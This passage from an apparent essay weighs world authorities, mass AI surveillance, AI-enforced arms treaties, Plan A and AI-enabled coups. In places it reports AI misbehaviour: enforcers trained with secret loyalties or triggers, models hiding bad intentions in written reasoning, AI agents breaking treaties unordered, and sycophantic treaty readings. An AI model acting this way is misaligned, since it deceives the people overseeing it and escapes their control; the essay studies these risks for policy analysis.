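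He thinks that with both remedies in place, the world could survive most vulnerabilities and safely keep inventing. Type 0 accidents are the hardest for this system to prevent, because the people in charge would have approved the experiment.

In Bostrom's argument, one superpower would be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution in an emergency. The argument doesn't require a democratic world government, so it doesn't show that the authority would be legitimate or that anyone could remove it.

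### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can talk to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces unless they are needed for an investigation. Other people and AI systems watch the officers for abuse.

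Bostrom says that a system costing about $140 per person per year could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. The $140 is a price at which the system would become affordable, not an estimate of what it would cost to build. He adds that at that price it would plausibly pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime, and so the cost of police, courts and prisons.

Because people make the decisions in this version, the panopticon would need a large and loyal staff. Suppose the AI flagged each of 8 billion people once a year, and an officer spent five minutes on each case. That would take about 330,000 officers working 2,000 hours a year. Flagging everyone once a month would take 4 million. A world authority would face the old problem that its officers have opinions of their own and may be loyal to their home countries. Replacing them with AI would turn the panopticon into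 an automated police force and remove the people best placed to notice if the authority started using the system against its critics.

### Keeping challengers down

Police surveillance that can find secret weapons laboratories can also find secret rebel armies. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how a world authority that already had military and economic dominance could use such surveillance to maintain that dominance.

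Such an authority would rely on aligned AI for everything it needed, including soldiers, energy and manufacturing. People therefore couldn't weaken it by refusing to work, even in a general strike of the kind that can bring down an ordinary government. Opponents would have to do something actively harmful. This would probably take a long series of risky steps, and the authority would have a chance to catch them at each one. It could also correct the system whenever it noticed that it had made a mistake.

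Finnveden and colleagues think the authority would have to control access to weapons above all. Rivals could try to build an army large enough to end its dominance, but this would be slow and easy to detect if the authority started far enough ahead. They could also try to destroy the authority, but this would take worldwide destruction, because it would keep copies of everything important in many places. Preventing such destruction might require extensive surveillance, but they argue that any civilization facing such weapons would need that anyway. The authority would also have to stop anyone from building a rival institution of similar economic or military strength.

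The same goes for rivals in space. Until the authority had claimed every place that people could reach, it would have to prevent unauthorized departures.

The authority would have less reason than a dictator to control ideas. Dictators censor books because soldiers and officials might read them and rebel, but reading can't make a loyal machine rebel. Finnveden and colleagues allow two possible exceptions. The machines' values might be stable only if they never encountered certain arguments, which is a problem for the defences against value drift. Or the authority might rely on a slower, more predictable form of AI and have to suppress research into anything better. They think neither restriction is likely to be necessary, although they also say that an AI watcher might not understand what a much more capable unaligned AI was doing. The authority might therefore have to ban AI systems more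 capable than its own, which would require close control of research and computing power.

This authority could make revolution impossible and still let people change its policies by voting. But if it stopped holding elections, they couldn't force it to resume them.

### What one AI watcher per person would cost

Finnveden and colleagues argue, based on the price of computing power, that a world authority could afford a separate AI of human ability to watch each person at all times. In 2022, eight A100s (Nvidia chips used to run AI) cost about $10 an hour to rent, and together they probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain.

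At $10 an hour, one watcher costs about $88,000 a year, and 8 billion watchers cost about $700 trillion. That is roughly six times the world's annual output of about $117 trillion. The table shows how the total cost changes with the hourly price.

| Price per watcher per hour | Yearly cost of 8 billion watchers | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (the 2022 price) | $700 trillion | 600% |
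| $2 | $140 trillion | 120% |
| 10 cents | $7 trillion | 6% |
| 1.7 cents | $1.2 trillion | 1% |

Rental prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract, but each dollar on the hourly price adds about $70 trillion a year. Even if the same computing power cost $2 an hour, the watchers would cost more than the world's annual output. The price would have to fall about 600-fold from its 2022 level to reduce the cost to 1 per cent of output, or about $146 per person per year, which is very close to Bostrom's $140.

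According to Finnveden and colleagues, the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. A 600-fold fall would take about 36 years at the slower rate and about 11 at the faster rate. They acknowledge that current hardware is approaching physical limits, but AGI could speed up progress in computing and make the world much richer. If world output grew tenfold, the price would have to fall only 60-fold.

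The world would also need far more chips. At eight A100s per watcher, 8 billion watchers would need 64 billion. Finnveden and colleagues say that in 2022 there were only enough to run a few million AI systems of this size. This count also excludes the cameras, drones and robots that would gather evidence and make arrests.

Universal human-level surveillance was therefore far too expensive at 2022 prices, but few authorities would need it. If each AI watched twenty people in turn, the cost per person would fall to a twentieth, and a simple program could screen out people who were asleep or watching television. Bostrom's panopticon saves money similarly, with cheap algorithms screening everything and an officer seeing only what they flag. Cost could delay the most extreme system for decades, but it would be unwise to rely on it to prevent milder ones.

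### Caplan's objection

Caplan made the main objection to such a world authority in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. When he previewed the chapter on Econlib (2005), he wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they didn't last very long. Killing within the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Nazi Germany lost the Second World War. Caplan then asked whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or were so only by an accident of circumstance.

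One of those circumstances was the existence of other countries, whose armies and prosperity had helped to undo totalitarian regimes. A totalitarian world government would have no other countries to face. Caplan worries that fear of other catastrophes could lead people to create the conditions for such a government. According to a summary of his view by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, fear of climate change, pandemics or advanced AI might lead governments to adopt policies that totalitarians could easily take over, such as widespread surveillance.

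In a later post on Econlib (2008), he quoted the chapter's estimate of a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that the estimate involved a lot of guesswork.

The objection is strongest against an authority with an automated force. Besides having no foreign enemies, it would have no officials who could lose faith and perhaps no ageing ruler, so a bad regime might escape all the causes of collapse in Caplan's examples.

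Relying on rival states as a safeguard is dangerous, however. It took a world war to remove Hitler, and if a state could safely strike first, rivalry between states would itself threaten civilization. Caplan's argument is a good reason not to abolish rival states lightly, but we can't conclude that keeping them is safer without estimating how likely they are to destroy one another.

### Estimates of stable totalitarianism

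80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* divides the danger into three steps: a totalitarian regime emerges, dominates all or a substantial part of the world, and then entrenches itself indefinitely. It treats the first step as likely, since about half of all countries are autocracies and the world is slightly less democratic than it was twenty years ago. A regime could dominate through conquest or threats, or by controlling a great power or a world government. Attempts at entrenchment have always failed so far, for reasons much like those Finnveden and colleagues list, but the overview explains how AI could help a dictator overcome these obstacles.

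The estimates in the overview divide the question slightly differently. 80,000 Hours asks whether AI will make permanent rule technically possible, whether someone will try to use it for that, and whether they will succeed. It puts the chance of success at 5 per cent if permanent rule is possible and someone tries, and the chance of all three happening over roughly the next century at below 1 per cent. Together, these figures imply a chance below 20 per cent that permanent rule will be possible and someone will attempt it. That seems low for a group that sees a significant chance of AI providing the means, given how many past rulers have wanted to stay in power. Even if both conditions were certain, the total would be only 5 per cent, so the low overall estimate comes mostly from the low chance of success.

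Caplan's 5 per cent covers a thousand years, ten times as long as the period in the 80,000 Hours estimate. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.5 per cent per century, which is close to the 80,000 Hours figure. This agreement is weak evidence, because both figures are guesses and they don't measure quite the same thing. Caplan counts only world governments that last at least a thousand years, while 80,000 Hours also counts regimes that dominate a large part of the world. The risk also probably isn't spread evenly over the thousand years if it depends on when someone builds sufficiently capable AI.

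The 5 per cent chance of success also has limited relevance to a world police force. 80,000 Hours says it is low partly because the rest of the world would resist any attempt at permanent rule. Once every country had given up its army, there would be nobody outside the system to resist. A would-be dictator would only need to win control of an authority that already governed the world. The chance of success would have to be estimated again for this case, and it could easily be much higher than 5 per cent.

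### Weighing the two risks

Bostrom recognizes most of these dangers. He says surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people blandly conventional because they know everything they say is recorded. As with the singleton, he fears there might be no way out if a bad ideology or special interest captured a world government. He also worries about bureaucratic decay and institutions too remote from the people they govern.

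In a note, Bostrom considers whether an AI police force could make the world more vulnerable. Today, a ruler who killed a large part of his own population would usually provoke a revolt and wreck the economy. If AI police could suppress any revolt and robots could do the work, those restraints would weaken. Bostrom adds that the ruler would probably also have less reason to kill people, since the police would keep him in power anyway and automation would make it cheap to give everyone a high standard of living. This is only reassuring if the ruler has no other motive for killing them.

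He presents his argument as one reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, and leaves open whether it outweighs the reasons against them. Critics sometimes miss this, as when *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, described his plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". When a reader objected, the essay's author conceded that the wording was a little sloppy but pointed out that the essay described his argument correctly elsewhere.

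Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build the police force after a black ball appeared. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow. International agreement could take even longer. The superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament.

Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. This would be risky, because it would create the means for what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce the risk, engineers could design the system so that several independent parties had to approve its use, and so that officials saw only the information they needed. He thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to this, but he leaves open how likely it is to work in practice. He also argues that a careful project begun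 in calm times might reduce the overall risk of tyranny, by preventing a worse project begun in a panic after the first city had been destroyed.

Whether the bargain is worth making depends on how much devastation the authority would prevent, how likely it is to become a tyranny, and how much worse permanent tyranny would be than devastation. Suppose, for illustration, that an authority would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but would have a 5 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The authority would be worth having only if permanent tyranny were less than 1.8 times as bad as devastation. Civilization could recover from the death of 15 per cent of the population, which is enough to count as devastation under Bostrom's definition, but by assumption it could never recover from a permanent tyranny. The case for the authority is much stronger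 if the technology it guards against could cause extinction, although 80,000 Hours thinks that stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse.

Others who take both risks seriously haven't settled the question. 80,000 Hours thinks the world may need international institutions with strong enforcement powers, but that totalitarians might capture them. It isn't sure how to weigh one risk against the other. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some kinds of permanence might protect freedom, since a society may have to make certain rules very stable to stop anyone from ever locking in worse ones. By contrast, the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* rejects world government altogether, partly because nobody could emigrate from it, and denies that the world's problems require it.

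Bostrom's argument supports a world authority only for suppressing acts that almost everyone strongly opposes and settling disputes that could devastate civilization. It doesn't justify letting the authority regulate religion, newspapers or ordinary crime, yet a tag worn around the neck would record all of those too. A law could limit what the police did with the recordings, but a government could repeal the law and use the same equipment.

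Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures. Governments could track dangerous materials and check the backgrounds of people who work in certain biological laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. None of this requires a world police force, and a tyrant could do much less with these powers than with a camera on every neck. But he warns that such measures cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time. For example, restricting DNA machines would not stop someone who had learned to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

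## A treaty enforced by jointly built machines

A world authority could begin with a treaty between two rival states rather than a conquest. The states could build AI systems together, or inspect each other's, and give those systems the power to enforce a bargain that neither side would trust the other to keep. MacAskill's Forethought essay mentions treaties under which both countries would align every AI system and robot in their armies and police forces with the treaty's text. He thinks each side could verify the other's machines, at least in principle, once researchers could read an AI's goals from its weights. Some of these treaties would probably appeal to both sides even if they weren't permanent, because they would avoid the waste of an economic conflict or a war.

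The states could also build a single common force with weapons of its own. That would be closer to Clark and Sohn's plan, with machines in place of recruits. A common force could attack a state that broke the rules, whereas treaty-bound machines in a national army might only refuse to help break them.

### Why states fight when a deal would suit both

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is almost always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach it. One reason is that each side hides or exaggerates its strength. For example, the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same planes over military parades more than once so that observers would overcount them. Another reason is the commitment problem, in which both rivals would gain from a deal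 but can't trust each other to keep it.

Suppose states A and B both claim a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of winning all of it, and that chance is worth 50. But A is growing faster, and in ten years its chance would be 80 per cent.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 40 | 40 |
| War in ten years | 70 | 10 |
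| Deal in ten years, with nothing to bind A | at least 70 | at most 30 |
| Enforced split, agreed now | 55 | 45 |

In ten years A could expect 70 from a war and wouldn't settle for less, leaving B with at most 30. B can get 40 by fighting now, so it attacks. Both would do better under an enforced split that gave A 55 and B 45 than in this war. A would promise that split today, but B knows that in ten years A could gain 15 by breaking the promise.

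The war happens because the shift in power is so large. A's prospects improve by 30, more than the 20 the two sides together would lose by fighting. If A's chance rose only to 65 per cent, A could demand 55 later, B could still get 45, and B would have no reason to attack.

An enforcer could prevent this war without being invincible. If its intervention cut A's chance of winning in ten years to below 65 per cent, A would expect less than 55 from breaking the deal, so it would do better to keep the deal.

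Fast progress in AI makes the commitment problem worse, since a country with a lead of a few months might soon be able to dictate to everyone else. It also makes a binding deal more valuable, if AI can enforce one, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest. The terms would depend heavily on timing. If the two sides waited to negotiate until A's chance of winning had reached 70 per cent, A could expect 60 from a war, so B could get no more than 40 even from an enforced split. The weaker side therefore has a reason to sign early, perhaps before anyone has tested the enforcer properly.

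### An enforcer that both sides could accept

Inside a country, the state solves the commitment problem by punishing people who break contracts. States have occasionally built an enforcer above themselves, as the American states did when they gave a federal government control of military power. Rival great powers have never trusted a global body with that much power. AI systems could serve as the enforcer only if they could construct a bargain and people trusted them to enforce it.

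Two AI negotiators with opposed goals could still reach a bargain. If each wanted the whole territory, they could avoid a war by holding a lottery for it with odds of 55 to 45, which would give each side the same expected share as dividing the territory 55 to 45. Only a negotiator that valued the other side's losses for their own sake would have a reason to refuse every such offer.

Each side would find it much harder to know what the enforcer would do, because an AI's weights alone don't show how it will behave. If the two sides trained the enforcer together, one team might sabotage it, for example by giving it a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its declared principal. Any tool for detecting sabotage could also be compromised.

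B could still accept some risk. Suppose a disloyal enforcer would leave B with nothing. The deal gives B 45 if the enforcer is honest, and war gives it 40, so B should sign if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below about 11 per cent. Joint training, joint custody of the weights and mutual inspection might all reduce that chance, but nobody knows how to estimate it nearly this precisely.

Optimists can argue that a president would hand weapons to a machine he shares with a rival, implausible as that may seem, because armies and economies will already depend on AI by then. The systems a leader trusts to run them will also explain to him why the deal is better than the alternative. This plausibly explains how leaders might come to agree, but it is a poor reason to think they would be right to. A leader who can't run his army without an AI is badly placed to question its advice. And if the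 two sides' AI negotiators were trained in similar ways, they might agree because they shared a flaw.

Such a settlement could start with an agreement on one kind of weapon and grow as each success made the next step easier. If it ended with machines holding all serious military power, it would be a singleton created without conquest. Its terms would still favour whoever was strong during the negotiations. If the AI systems served political leaders instead of their countries, the leaders of the major powers could divide the world among themselves at everyone else's expense.

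### Machines that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a more modest arrangement in which each state keeps its own machines. A treaty-following agent is an AI system that generally obeys its government but refuses any action that would violate a particular treaty. If a general ordered one to disable a rival's power grid, and the treaty protected power grids, the agent would refuse and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative.

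The article argues that ordinary loyal AI would make treaties harder to keep. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and they worry about prosecution and foreign sanctions. AIs loyal only to their government, which the article calls "henchmen", would have none of these restraints. They might even break a treaty without orders because they judged that their government would benefit. Other countries couldn't tell whether the government had ordered the breach, so even a government that meant to keep its word would struggle to prove it.

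A treaty-following agent differs from a common force because it must avoid violating the treaty itself but need not punish violations by others. If B used other machines to break the treaty, A's agents would not automatically go to war to stop it. Each government would also remain in command of its own forces and might have a right to withdraw from the treaty. If A could give a year's notice once it had become stronger, its agents would keep the promise for one more year, and B would be no safer than before. To solve the commitment problem, the treaty would have to prevent A from withdrawing or from replacing its agents.

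In the version the article describes in most detail, the agent reasons in writing before it acts. It looks for ways its goal or plan might break the treaty, finds the relevant provisions and considers the plausible readings of each. If the text is unclear, it may consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitration body. It then estimates the likelihood of a breach and refuses if this exceeds an acceptable level of legal risk, which the treaty could define. To save computing power, agents could use rules of thumb for routine decisions and investigate only the doubtful ones, as people do.

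The acceptable risk of a breach from each action would have to be very low. If it were 5 per cent, an agent could take a thousand actions that each had a 4 per cent risk, and would commit about 40 breaches on average.

### Interpretation and loopholes

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could write far more detailed treaties than they do now, because AI can read very long documents quickly. A treaty could set separate rules for a single military base or undersea cable, and could include rules that would apply only if someone invented a certain technology. But longer treaties could contain more contradictions, and diplomats might lack the time or political agreement to write them.

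An agent might look for a loophole, reasoning that the treaty doesn't apply to it because treaties bind states and it is neither a state nor legally an agent of one. The article's simplest remedy is a clause listing the AI models that the treaty covers. It also argues that international law should treat the agents' actions as the conduct of the state that deployed them. It advises against making the agents legal persons in international law, since this would obscure their government's responsibility. Governments could exploit loopholes too, for example by giving a forbidden job to a ministry whose machines the treaty didn't cover.

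Even if both governments were honest, their agents might interpret the same sentence of the treaty differently. Language models tend to give answers that please their users, so each side's agents could come to favour interpretations that suited their own government. The states could write their own rules of interpretation and name a tribunal to settle disputes, but the agents would then need to accept rulings against the government they served.

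Evidence on AI's legal ability is mixed. The article reports that researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a well-known international law contest. The arguments received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, though judges found their substantive analysis weaker than their organization. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that language models could correctly describe how to identify a rule of customary international law but didn't use that method when answering a question. Instead, the models searched the general literature, including reports by non-profits that don't count as evidence of what states do.

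Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but better legal reasoning wouldn't by itself make their written reasoning an accurate record of how they decided. In some experiments, training that penalized bad intentions in a model's written reasoning taught it to hide them. The article suggests that the parties could test the agents until both sides found their decisions acceptable, whether or not the agents reasoned as lawyers do. Such tests could still miss a disloyal machine that behaved well until it received a secret signal.

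### Inspecting a rival's army

Before relying on such a treaty, each government would want to know several things about the other's forces:

- Each machine runs the model that the inspectors examined, and nobody has altered it or its instructions since.
- The model would obey the treaty even when it believed that nobody was watching, and it has no secret loyalty.
- The treaty covers every machine that could do the forbidden thing, whichever ministry owns it.
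- The other side has no undeclared machines.

To check the model, inspectors would need close access to the software that runs the other side's army. An engineer with that access could also look for inputs that made the software fail in battle. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that the conflict between transparency and security has helped defeat arms control agreements before. It suggests that machines designed to comply might need less intrusive monitoring. Inspectors might have less reason to monitor a rival's daily operations, but they would have to examine the machines' design, which may be more sensitive.

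The two sides could limit what leaks by, for example, building a sealed computer together, running the secret model inside it on agreed tests, and letting only the results out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, discusses methods of this general kind, including mutual checks of hardware and code and "confidential computing", which protects data while a computer is processing it. Its assessment of verifying international agreements on AI is fairly hopeful, but it warns that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons faces severe political challenges. An automated force would consist largely of such devices. A combat drone is harder to monitor than a data centre because it moves around and could receive new software in the field, while a data centre stays in one place and uses a conspicuous amount of electricity.

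A jointly built force would avoid some of this difficulty, because both sides would already know how it worked. But they would also know its weaknesses, so they would be the best equipped to defeat it.

### The years before the force is ready

A common force would take time to build, and the commitment problem would remain until it was ready. In the example, B loses nothing by waiting as long as A's chance of winning a war does not rise above 70 per cent. At 70 per cent, an unbound A could demand 60, which would leave B with the 40 it could get by fighting now. If A's chance seemed likely to reach 80 per cent before the force was ready, B would have the same reason to attack as if there were no treaty.

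A would also be tempted to delay the project or break out at the last moment, because it would lose the chance to use its growing advantage once the enforcer started working. The states would probably have to freeze the balance of power first, by limiting the weapons and AI systems that were changing it. For the first few years, that freeze would depend on ordinary inspectors and national armies.

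The two sides could reduce the danger by transferring weapons in small steps, each shifting the balance of power too little to make war worthwhile for either side. This would give them time to test the machines on minor tasks, but it would also give a new government on either side more time to decide against the treaty. The last step would still be dangerous, because afterwards neither side could defend itself if the force turned out to be disloyal.

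### Undeclared machines

Treaty-following agents can't do much about a secret army of machines that don't follow the treaty. A common force could search for such an army and destroy it, but only if the force were stronger than whatever it found. The less certain the inspectors were that they had counted everything, the larger the common force would have to be.

The most detailed estimates of what a state could hide concern computer chips and come from *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human, until 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict it. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says the group expects inspectors to be able to find 98.5 per cent of existing AI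 chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and inspectors could trace many of the others through sales records. The group assumes that each side hides the remaining 1.5 per cent and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

The AI Futures Project puts a covert project's chance of success at less than 10 per cent in its scenario, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worth it. A reader of the group's blog objected that China would gain from slowing America down even if its own secret project failed. The objection seems right but incomplete. If a failed attempt brought no penalty, even a small chance of world domination could be attractive, so the punishment for cheating matters as well as the odds of success.

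Counting chips also works better for detecting secret AI development than for detecting a secret army. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but a state that already had a capable model could run copies of it on far fewer. Inspectors looking for a secret army would have to watch drone and robot factories too.

### The MIRI agreement

Two recent plans for controlling AI show how much states might achieve without a common force. In both, governments would, at least at first, verify each other's behaviour and use their own power against violators.

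The stricter plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join.

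The agreement would ban training any AI using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips, about $500,000 for 16 in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips.

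The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods reduce the number of chips needed to cheat. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after four years a hidden 1.5 per cent of the world's chips could train any AI that the entire stock could have trained at the start. To detect banned research, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. *Article IX* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also place auditors inside some high-risk organisations. The auditors would report to an executive council while keeping as much sensitive information confidential as they could.

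A country that openly built towards superintelligence would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the work by other means. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, Scher (2025) includes destroying infrastructure among the possible measures. Such measures would probably work against a small country, but if the violator were China or the United States, the other would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power, much as under the Baruch Plan. The agreement can't solve this by having a highly capable AI enforce it, because it aims to stop progress before anyone builds one.

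### Plan A

Plan A would allow much more AI. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones to data centres that the other side could inspect. In the mid-2030s they would pause AI development at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to study alignment until around 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in an interview that each country would regulate its own companies while everyone could check what the others were doing (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). There would be no single global regulator.

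The monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars at first and then add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Time may be a bigger problem than money. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, many essential verification systems don't exist yet. He adds that the scenario moves from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

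The politics are also unpromising. The plan's creators give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it did, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends limiting the proposed talks between the two governments to a modest exchange of technical practices, excluding export controls and anything like an arms control deal.

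If a party broke the agreement, its rival would destroy its data centres. Tom Davidson examines this threat in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within America's. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep running. If China detected a violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres.

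The threat is necessary because Plan A holds back software but lets the world accumulate chips. Davidson calculates that the stock of computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes AI improve itself about five times faster. At that rate, if the deal collapsed, self-improvement that would once have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation might be too late.

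Davidson's main worry is that the injured party wouldn't carry out its threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears retaliation. Plan A requires the victim of cheating to attack, even though it expects to lose its own data centres in return. By 2040, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States. After mutual destruction, each would have only what it had kept in protected storage, and China would have a tenth as much as the United States. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A Chinese leader who discovered American cheating might therefore prefer to join the race rather than attack.

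This is another commitment problem. Both governments would benefit today if each could make its threat believable, but each would have good reasons to back down when it had to carry the threat out. Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems as the stock of chips grows. They would bomb the data centres if they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. Plan A would then have its own automated force, with a single, very destructive task.

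Threats from such a force would be believable because it couldn't hesitate, but this would also make its mistakes hard to stop. Suppose it checked 100 data centres every day and wrongly detected a violation once in a million checks. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 31 per cent, and the response to each could destroy a large part of two economies. The machines could wait for a second check, but the delay would help a cheat who needed only a day or two.

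There are ways to make the threat less necessary. Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting software advance slowly, so that a collapse would be less explosive. *Additional research for Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, agrees that a version that mainly limited computing power would be easier to enforce. But progress through software may produce AI systems whose reasoning people can't read, and those would be harder to align.

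Plan A would eventually give weapons to AI systems. Around 2040, once researchers were very confident that these systems were fully aligned, governments would hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents and party leaders would still make policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Davidson's proposal would arm AI systems earlier. Its bombers would need a reliable AI to command them during the 2030s, but for most of that decade Plan A would keep its most capable systems in guarded data centres because nobody could yet be sure they were aligned.

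## How a faction could seize an automated force

The last stage of Plan A relies on an AI to guard the nuclear missiles and refuse orders from anyone attempting a coup. This would be difficult, because people who stage coups usually claim to be the lawful government. Replacing soldiers with machines would also have its largest effect on coups. At present, a plotter has to find soldiers who will help him and hope that the rest stay in their barracks, but if he controlled the machines, he might not have to persuade anyone.

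*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. The report covers national governments, but a world authority with an automated force would have the same weaknesses and fewer ways to recover.

### Soldiers who refused and soldiers who obeyed

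East Germany's government wanted to end the weekly protests in Leipzig on Monday 9 October 1989. It openly threatened to use firearms and had 8,000 security personnel waiting, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*. Word spread that hospitals had cleared whole wards and prepared extra blood, according to Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall*, but at least 70,000 people still marched.

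Nobody fired on the marchers. The city's police chief suggested a retreat. According to Museum in der Runden Ecke, Erich Honecker, the party leader in Berlin, was unavailable. Helmut Hackenberg, the local party official in charge, ordered the forces to do nothing unless the marchers attacked, and the marchers did not attack. He telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior Politburo member, to ask whether to break up the march at the main station as planned, but by then, according to Chronik der Mauer, the outcome was already decided. Honecker resigned nine days later, and the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November.

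The decision not to start a massacre came from a few local officials, not from a mutiny. They had no clear orders from the capital and faced nearly nine marchers for every man they had. With 8,000 armed robots, they would have had no men to lose and no doubt that the robots would shoot. Berlin's silence might also have made things worse if the robots already had instructions to clear the street.

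In August 1991, some soldiers in Moscow refused to support a coup. A group of senior Soviet officials had confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into the capital. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with thousands of supporters outside. The plotters wanted the KGB's Alpha commando unit to storm the building, but its officers refused. Some army commanders stalled, and a few tank crews joined Yeltsin's side. After three civilians died in a clash with armoured vehicles, the defence minister withdrew the troops. The coup collapsed after three days, and the Soviet Union was dissolved by the end of the year.

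The plotters included the heads of the army, the KGB and the interior ministry, so they formally commanded nearly every armed man in the country. If those men had been machines that obeyed whoever held those offices, the plot would probably have succeeded.

In June 1989 Chinese soldiers obeyed orders and shot their way through crowds to Tiananmen Square in Beijing, killing hundreds of people at the very least. One general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops into the city. He went to prison, and other officers led his troops in. The Communist Party still governs China. Marchers in Leipzig four months later feared the same treatment, and Krenz had praised the crackdown, according to the BBC's *East Germany 1989*.

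So human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard. Xu's refusal to lead troops into Beijing failed because his superiors could replace him. In Moscow, enough people refused at about the same time that the plotters ran out of replacements. An army running copies of one AI model would not have soldiers who disagree with each other, so if one copy obeyed an order, the others would too. But if the model's designers had successfully taught it to refuse such orders, commanders could not get around a refusal by replacing one copy with another.

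*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which security forces restrain a government. They can refuse its orders, and the government has to be a little afraid of them. If it treats its soldiers and police too badly, or does too much harm to the people they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does.

This fear is harder to see than a refusal because it mainly keeps rulers from giving orders in the first place. A ruler who needs human soldiers pays them and hesitates to starve the villages where their parents live, but robots have no parents there. Kulveit and colleagues add that people have always had revolution as a last resort, and that AI surveillance might let a state predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any pressure on the government. A state that could do this would have stopped the 70,000 before they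 gathered in the street.

Some researchers think that even without a coup, a lawfully elected government that no longer depended on its citizens to fight, work or pay taxes could gradually stop caring what they wanted. The same might happen to a world authority, though a coup would bring it about much faster.

### An army loyal to one person

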